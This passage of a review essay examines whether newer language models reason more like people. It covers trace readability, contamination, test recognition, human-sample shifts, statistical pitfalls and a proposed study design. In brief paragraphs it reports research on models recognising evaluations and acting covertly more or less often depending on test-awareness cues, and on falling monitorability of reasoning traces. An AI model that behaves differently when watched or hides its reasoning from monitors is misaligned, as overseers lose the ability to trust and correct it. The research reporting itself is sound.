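In 2025, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by rewarding correct answers without first showing the model example solutions, often switched languages within a trace. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, and reported that this slightly lowered performance. The drop may mean that mixing languages helped the model, or only that training a model for two goals makes it a little worse at each. Many bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing matters less here than the fact that DeepSeek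 had to add a reward to keep the traces readable.

Models may not need readable words to reason. Arthur cites studies in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written steps on some tasks, and in which a model reasoned entirely in its internal lists of numbers. *Looped transformers* pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts fear their spread could eventually lead to models whose reasoning steps people can't follow at all.

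Researchers are still working out how to measure readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores traces on their length, how much they repeat themselves and how often they change direction. It also tests whether a weaker model can finish a problem when given the beginning of a trace. This last test is valuable because a private shorthand could be short and free of repetition but still incomprehensible. None of these scores measures similarity to human thought. People's scratch work is full of repetition and false starts, so removing these from a trace could make it more readable but less like human work.

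A related property, *monitorability*, is how well an observer can detect from a model's trace what the model is doing, such as breaking a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in the model's safety overview.

A model whose traces drift away from ordinary language isn't necessarily thinking less like a person, because human reasoning may not happen in language either. Arthur summarises brain-scan evidence that language and problem-solving use different brain networks, and evidence that people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language to brain damage, can still reason logically. De Varda told MIT News that R1-style traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He infers that the real computation probably takes place outside language, as he believes it does in people.

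### What a trace reveals about the process

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether two large reasoning models had already settled on an answer while their traces still showed them weighing the options. Its researchers used probes, small programs that try to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. The models often wrote as if they were deliberating when their internal activity already pointed to an answer, especially early in the traces for easier tasks. But turning points such as "wait" tended to appear in responses where the model was genuinely uncertain, so parts of a trace can be informative even if the whole is not a faithful record.

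In another study, described by Quanta Magazine (2026), researchers removed half of the reasoning and the models' performance barely fell. This shows that much of the text wasn't needed, but a person's notes might also still be usable with half their lines removed. Quanta also cites a position paper in which Kambhampati's research group urges people to stop describing these tokens as thinking. Researchers quoted in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) similarly argue that a trace may look like neat human scratch work without serving the same purpose.

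This matters for studies that classify traces by the kind of thinking they seem to contain. One analysis of more than 170,000 traces, reported by The Decoder, found that models fall back on simple default strategies when tasks get harder. Collins and colleagues found that R1 mentioned whether a game was balanced in 86% of its traces about fun, compared with 56% for GPT-4. These findings are reliable as descriptions of what the models wrote, but the text alone can't show whether the models used those strategies or whether balance affected R1's ratings.

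People's accounts of their own reasoning have the same weakness. The researchers quoted by TechTalks doubt that people have direct access to their own thought processes. Someone who has seen the potato and camera puzzle before might remember the answer, yet sincerely say she worked it out with algebra. An inaccurate trace is therefore not a sign that a model is unlike a person, and a trace that reads like a person's explanation may resemble only what people say about their thinking, rather than the thinking itself.

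People often explain an answer after reaching it, but a reasoning model writes its trace before the answer and produces each token from all the text before it. The trace can therefore affect the answer even when it describes the computation wrongly. Researchers can test for this by deleting a step or replacing it with a false one, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes. They can't edit a person's private thoughts, but they could give people and models the same half-finished solution containing a mistake and compare how often each detects it.

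## Problems that affect every comparison across generations

To learn whether models are becoming more like people, researchers have to repeat an experiment that compares a model with people, using models released years apart. The results can then differ for reasons unrelated to how the models think. For example, the questions may have leaked into the training text, or the people in the comparison may have changed.

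### Everything changes at once

A new model usually has more parameters, newer training text and different post-training from the model it replaces. Companies also add hidden instructions to what users type into a chatbot, and can change them at any time. Some of these changes may cancel out. Suppose a researcher could mix old and new parts, and scored each combination out of 100 for human similarity:

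| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 50 | 42 |
| New base model | 58 | 50 |

An old product and a new one could both score 50, so that comparing them shows no change, even though the new base model scores 8 points higher than the old one and post-training lowers its score by 8 points more. Binz and colleagues found both trends in Qwen, where base models improved across generations while post-training lowered their scores by more.

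Statistics can partly separate the causes. For models with openly published parameters, Wu and colleagues fitted the formula

match with people = *b*₁ × log₁₀(number of parameters) + *b*₂ × release date

On text experiments, *b*₂ was 0.010 per year, not statistically distinguishable from zero. At that rate, R² would rise by only 0.1 over a decade for models of the same size. But the formula has no term for training text or post-training, and it can't include commercial models whose size is secret.

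The effect of a model's size can also be mistaken for the effect of an ability. Psychologists infer general abilities from groups of tests on which the same people do well. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) finds that the main "ability" this method identifies in language models seems to be largely a proxy for their number of parameters. A researcher who found that human similarity rises with reasoning ability might therefore have found only that it rises with size. Kearns's alternative method lets size influence abilities and abilities influence test scores, and it allows for measurement error. It fitted the scores better and was more accurate on tests it hadn't been fitted to.

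Comparing models that differ in only one respect is better still. A base model and the assistant made from it differ only in post-training. Copies of a model saved during training differ only in how much training they have had, and the Pythia models differ only in size.

Even comparing base–assistant pairs doesn't show whether Qwen3.5's wider gap comes from its newer post-training or from something about its base model. A developer could find out by applying the new post-training to an old base model (the top right cell of the table). Outsiders can do this only where the whole training recipe is public, as it is for the Olmo family.

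### Models that disappear

OpenAI has retired GPT-3-davinci-003, one of the models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, so researchers outside the company can no longer give it new puzzles. They can only reuse its published answers to questions asked at the time. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Lin (2025) warns about such silent updates in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* and asks researchers to record the version, date, settings, exact prompts and raw outputs.

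Companies often hide their models' probabilities too, so researchers can't directly calculate the probability a model gave to a person's response. They can estimate it by asking the same question many times, but this works badly for unusual responses. If a model gives a response 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs (0.95¹⁰). The estimate is then zero, which makes the negative log-likelihood infinite.

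Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per trial and found that its answers hardly varied, so they asked the models to write out a distribution of answers and compared that with the spread of people's answers. This is a reasonable substitute, but if a study scored older models on their probabilities and newer ones on the distributions they wrote out, the change of method alone could look like a change in the models.

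Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model can still test it in ten years. For closed models, the best remedy is to run a large standard set of questions soon after release and save every output.

### Tests that models remember or recognise

Developers train models on textbooks and websites that describe famous experiments along with the right answers. A later model may therefore seem more rational because it recalls those answers, or more human because it recalls what participants usually did. Researchers call it *contamination* when test material leaks into training data.

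Contamination may vary with the type of model as well as its age. When Wu and colleagues asked models to name the paper that reported an experiment, commercial models gave the exact title 3.3% of the time on average, and open models 0.1%.

Slightly changing a familiar question can reveal that a model relies on the original wording. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 could follow a character's false belief. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the story put an object *on* a box instead of *in* it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' responses, even Centaur's, then differed notably from people's. Such failures don't prove that a model memorised the original question, because it could instead have learned a shallow rule that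 happened to work on that question.

The best remedy is to write new questions and give them to people as well, in case the new ones are harder. Researchers can then calculate

familiarity bonus = (model's score on old questions − its score on new ones) − (people's score on old questions − their score on new ones)

Suppose a model gets 95% of the old questions right and 80% of the new ones, while people get 40% and 38%. The model does 15 points better on the old questions and people do 2 points better, so the model's extra advantage on old questions is 13 points. If that advantage grows with each generation, some of the apparent gain in rationality comes from recall.

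A model can also recognise that it is taking a test it has never seen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises a study in which Needham and colleagues asked leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and the models scored well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models mention being tested more often after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct solutions. Newer models have generally had more of this training, so they may notice tests more often.

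The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In one study, adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Much of this research concerns safety tests, and models seem to be more sensitive to those than to tests of ability, so the effect on a reasoning puzzle may be smaller.

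A comparison with people isn't unfair just because models recognise the test, since people in experiments also know they are being tested. But recognition distorts a trend if newer models recognise tests more often and answer differently when they do. Researchers can check for this by disguising half the questions as ordinary requests. For instance, a user with a receipt for a potato and a camera might ask what the camera cost.

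### Which people, and in which year

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised psychologists for basing broad claims about people on samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Studies that compare models with "humans" have the same problem.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave an OpenAI model questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, trust and politics, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with people's average answers. This correlation tended to be weaker the more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance). The model's answers were most similar to those from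 the United States and Uruguay, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the least similar.

Culture also affects which things people group together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. People in Western societies are more likely to pair hair with beard. On 20 such sets of three, the model's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A map of concepts based on people's similarity judgements may therefore depend on where those people live.

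Atari and colleagues tested one model at one time, so they didn't measure a trend. But if a later model learned from more languages and its answers moved away from American ones and towards Ethiopian ones, the change would count as divergence in a study with only American participants and as convergence in one with only Ethiopian participants.

The age of the human participants can also affect which model looks most human. The people in Wang and colleagues' gambling study had an average age of 20.9. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as they did, and earlier models gambled less. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that older adults take fewer risks than younger ones, so an earlier model might have matched an older group better.

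The human data can also change over time, because participants may ask a chatbot for help. Suppose a model matches 60% of people's own answers and 95% of the answers they copy from a chatbot. If people copy 1% of their answers, the measured match is 60.35%, close to the true 60%. If they copy 80%, the measured match is 88%, which makes the model look far more humanlike than it is.

Recent estimates of how many participants use AI are almost that far apart. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two recruitment websites in 2025. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific for using AI, but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They inferred AI use from behaviour such as copying and pasting and couldn't confirm it, so the Mechanical Turk figure may include people who were careless in other ways.

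Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the times when the workers were taking part in studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see whether people used other chatbots, or lower, because they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

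Human data from Prolific seem mostly sound for now. Data from before ChatGPT avoid the problem of participants using AI to answer, but later models may have learned from the published results of those studies. New data reduce that risk but may include AI-written answers. The safest remedy is to collect new answers from people in a supervised room.

People who never use a chatbot may still be picking up its habits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports a sudden rise, across about 740,000 hours of podcasts, in words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and describes an analysis that attributes the rise to ChatGPT. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise of such words in unscripted speech but is more cautious about the cause, because nobody can observe how people would have spoken without ChatGPT and some of the words may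 already have been spreading. The rise in writing was much sharper, probably because people use AI to write.

People can pick up a word such as "delve" without changing how they think. But changes in vocabulary could still affect comparisons based on language, since readers may come to expect the word as strongly as a model predicts it. Researchers can detect such changes by giving the same questions to a new group of people every few years.

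### What counts as a fair test

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes *competence*, meaning what a mind or machine knows, from *performance*, meaning what it does when someone tests that knowledge. He gives the example of babies, who stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface because they expect things to fall. They still drop their toys as if they didn't know this, because they have poor control of their hands.

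A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference in competence than the failure to speak.

Firestone recommends three ways to make tests fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, for example by restricting a language model's memory before comparing the model with human readers. They can give people a machine's limits, such as having to choose from a fixed list of answers. Or they can give people and machines different versions of a task, each chosen to best reveal their knowledge, as psychologists do when they measure where babies look.

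A test can create a false trend if it handicaps older models more than newer ones. If two models can predict equally well what most people would choose, but only the newer one reliably answers in the required format, the newer one will look more human-like. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) describes this problem in smaller models, and older models are often smaller. Leaving out instructions or practice trials can handicap a model in the same way.

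Wu and colleagues wrote each experiment as a single file that produces the web page for people and the prompt for models, so people and models get closely matched instructions. Converting an experiment takes about an hour. The format doesn't yet support tasks in which the next question depends on the previous answer, such as repeated games.

Identical instructions aren't always fair, as the babies show. Lin adds that the same question may not measure the same thing in people and models. Some models agree both that they are introverts and that they are extroverts, so their average score on a personality test means little. Lin recommends checking that answers to different questions are related in the same way in both groups before comparing averages, and doing the same when comparing versions of a model.

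Critics can also be unfair to machines by comparing them with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". If a model contradicts itself in 10% of its answers, critics should compare that rate with how often people contradict themselves on the same questions.

### How easily chance produces a trend

Four successive models that differ for reasons unrelated to their dates can still fall into a neat order. Four different scores can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. One rises at every step and one falls at every step, so a steady trend occurs by chance 1 time in 12. If a study has eight unrelated measures, the probability that at least one shows a steady trend is

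1 − (11/12)⁸ = 0.50

Running each model more times measures its score more precisely, but the order of the four scores can still be a coincidence.

The calculation also assumes that each model is unrelated to the one before, but developers often reuse data and methods, and sometimes train the old model further. Suppose instead that each model's score starts from its predecessor's and is equally likely to rise or fall. Four models are separated by three steps, and all three go in the same direction 1 time in 4.

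| Number of models | Steady trend by chance if models are unrelated | At least one among eight measures | Steady trend by chance if each model drifts from the last | At least one among eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 96% | 50% | over 99% |
| 4 | 8% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% | 13% | 66% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 2% | 6% | 40% |

Wang and colleagues compared four OpenAI models on eleven measures of choice and mood. If the models and measures were unrelated, at least one measure would show a steady trend by chance 62% of the time. The clearest trend was in the randomness of choices, which fell significantly at every step. The models do differ in randomness, but that doesn't establish that the next model will be even less random. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a change in technology could break the trends they found.

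Researchers can also overestimate how much data they have if they treat repeated runs of one model, such as the 1,000 answers per question that Atari and colleagues drew, as separate people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that this makes the results look too certain. For a claim about a whole generation, the standard error is

√(*B*²/*m* + *W*²/(*m* × *r*))

where *m* is the number of models, *r* the number of runs of each, *B* the spread between models and *W* the spread between runs of the same model. Suppose both spreads are 10 points. With 30 runs of one model, the standard error is 10.2 points, although a researcher who looked only at the runs would calculate 1.8. With three runs each of ten models, it falls to 3.7 for the same number of runs.

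Even those ten models aren't fully independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that newer models partly derive from older ones, because developers deliberately train on older models' output or can't filter it out of their data. If the correlation between any two models is ρ, then *m* models carry about as much information as

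*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8.

### A design for a long-running study

A study that avoided most of these faults would follow at least three open model families from different developers. For each generation, it would test a base model and the assistant built from it, keeping model sizes as constant as the releases allow. The researchers would store every model on their own computers and run it without hidden instructions. They would include a family with copies saved during training, such as Pythia, to measure the effect of training alone. They would also test commercial assistants on release and save the outputs, but analyse those results separately.

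Each year, a program would generate several hundred new questions of fixed types, such as trick questions, gambles and odd-one-out choices. The researchers would divide these into three sets:

- an open set, which they publish so that others can check the work
- a private set, which they also give to commercial models
- a sealed set, which never leaves their own computers and which only the stored models answer

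If a later model does better on the open set than on the sealed one, and people don't, contamination is the likely cause. Half of each set would look like ordinary requests, to show whether recognising a test changes how a model responds.

Perhaps 200 adults of all ages in each of five culturally different countries would answer the questions every year, in supervised rooms without phones. People and models would get the same instructions and practice questions. The researchers would also run a second version of the test adapted to the models and report both results, since either version could be unfair. They would report similarity for each country separately before calculating any average.

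The researchers would put some of the sealed questions to new people every year and run the oldest stored models on each year's new questions. This would separate three kinds of change:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in similarity would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and people's answers | The newer model is more or less like those people |
| The people | Questions and model | People have changed |
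| The questions | Model and group of people | The new questions aren't equivalent to the old ones |

Before collecting data, the researchers would publish one main measure for each type of question and the result that would count as a trend. They would report scores relative to the noise ceiling, show κ beside the highest value the accuracies allow, and give both the number and the share of human-like errors.

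Better comparisons would count each model family, rather than each run, as one observation. If scores drift at random, a family of four generations has a 1 in 4 chance of moving steadily in one direction, but three unrelated families have only a 1 in 256 chance of all moving steadily in the same direction. Adding families is therefore more useful than adding runs, and quicker than waiting for new generations. The true chance of such a coincidence would be higher than 1 in 256, because developers copy each other's methods and train on each other's output.

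The researchers could get a first result without waiting years. Four generations of Qwen, from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, already have open base models and assistants, and all of them could answer questions written this year.
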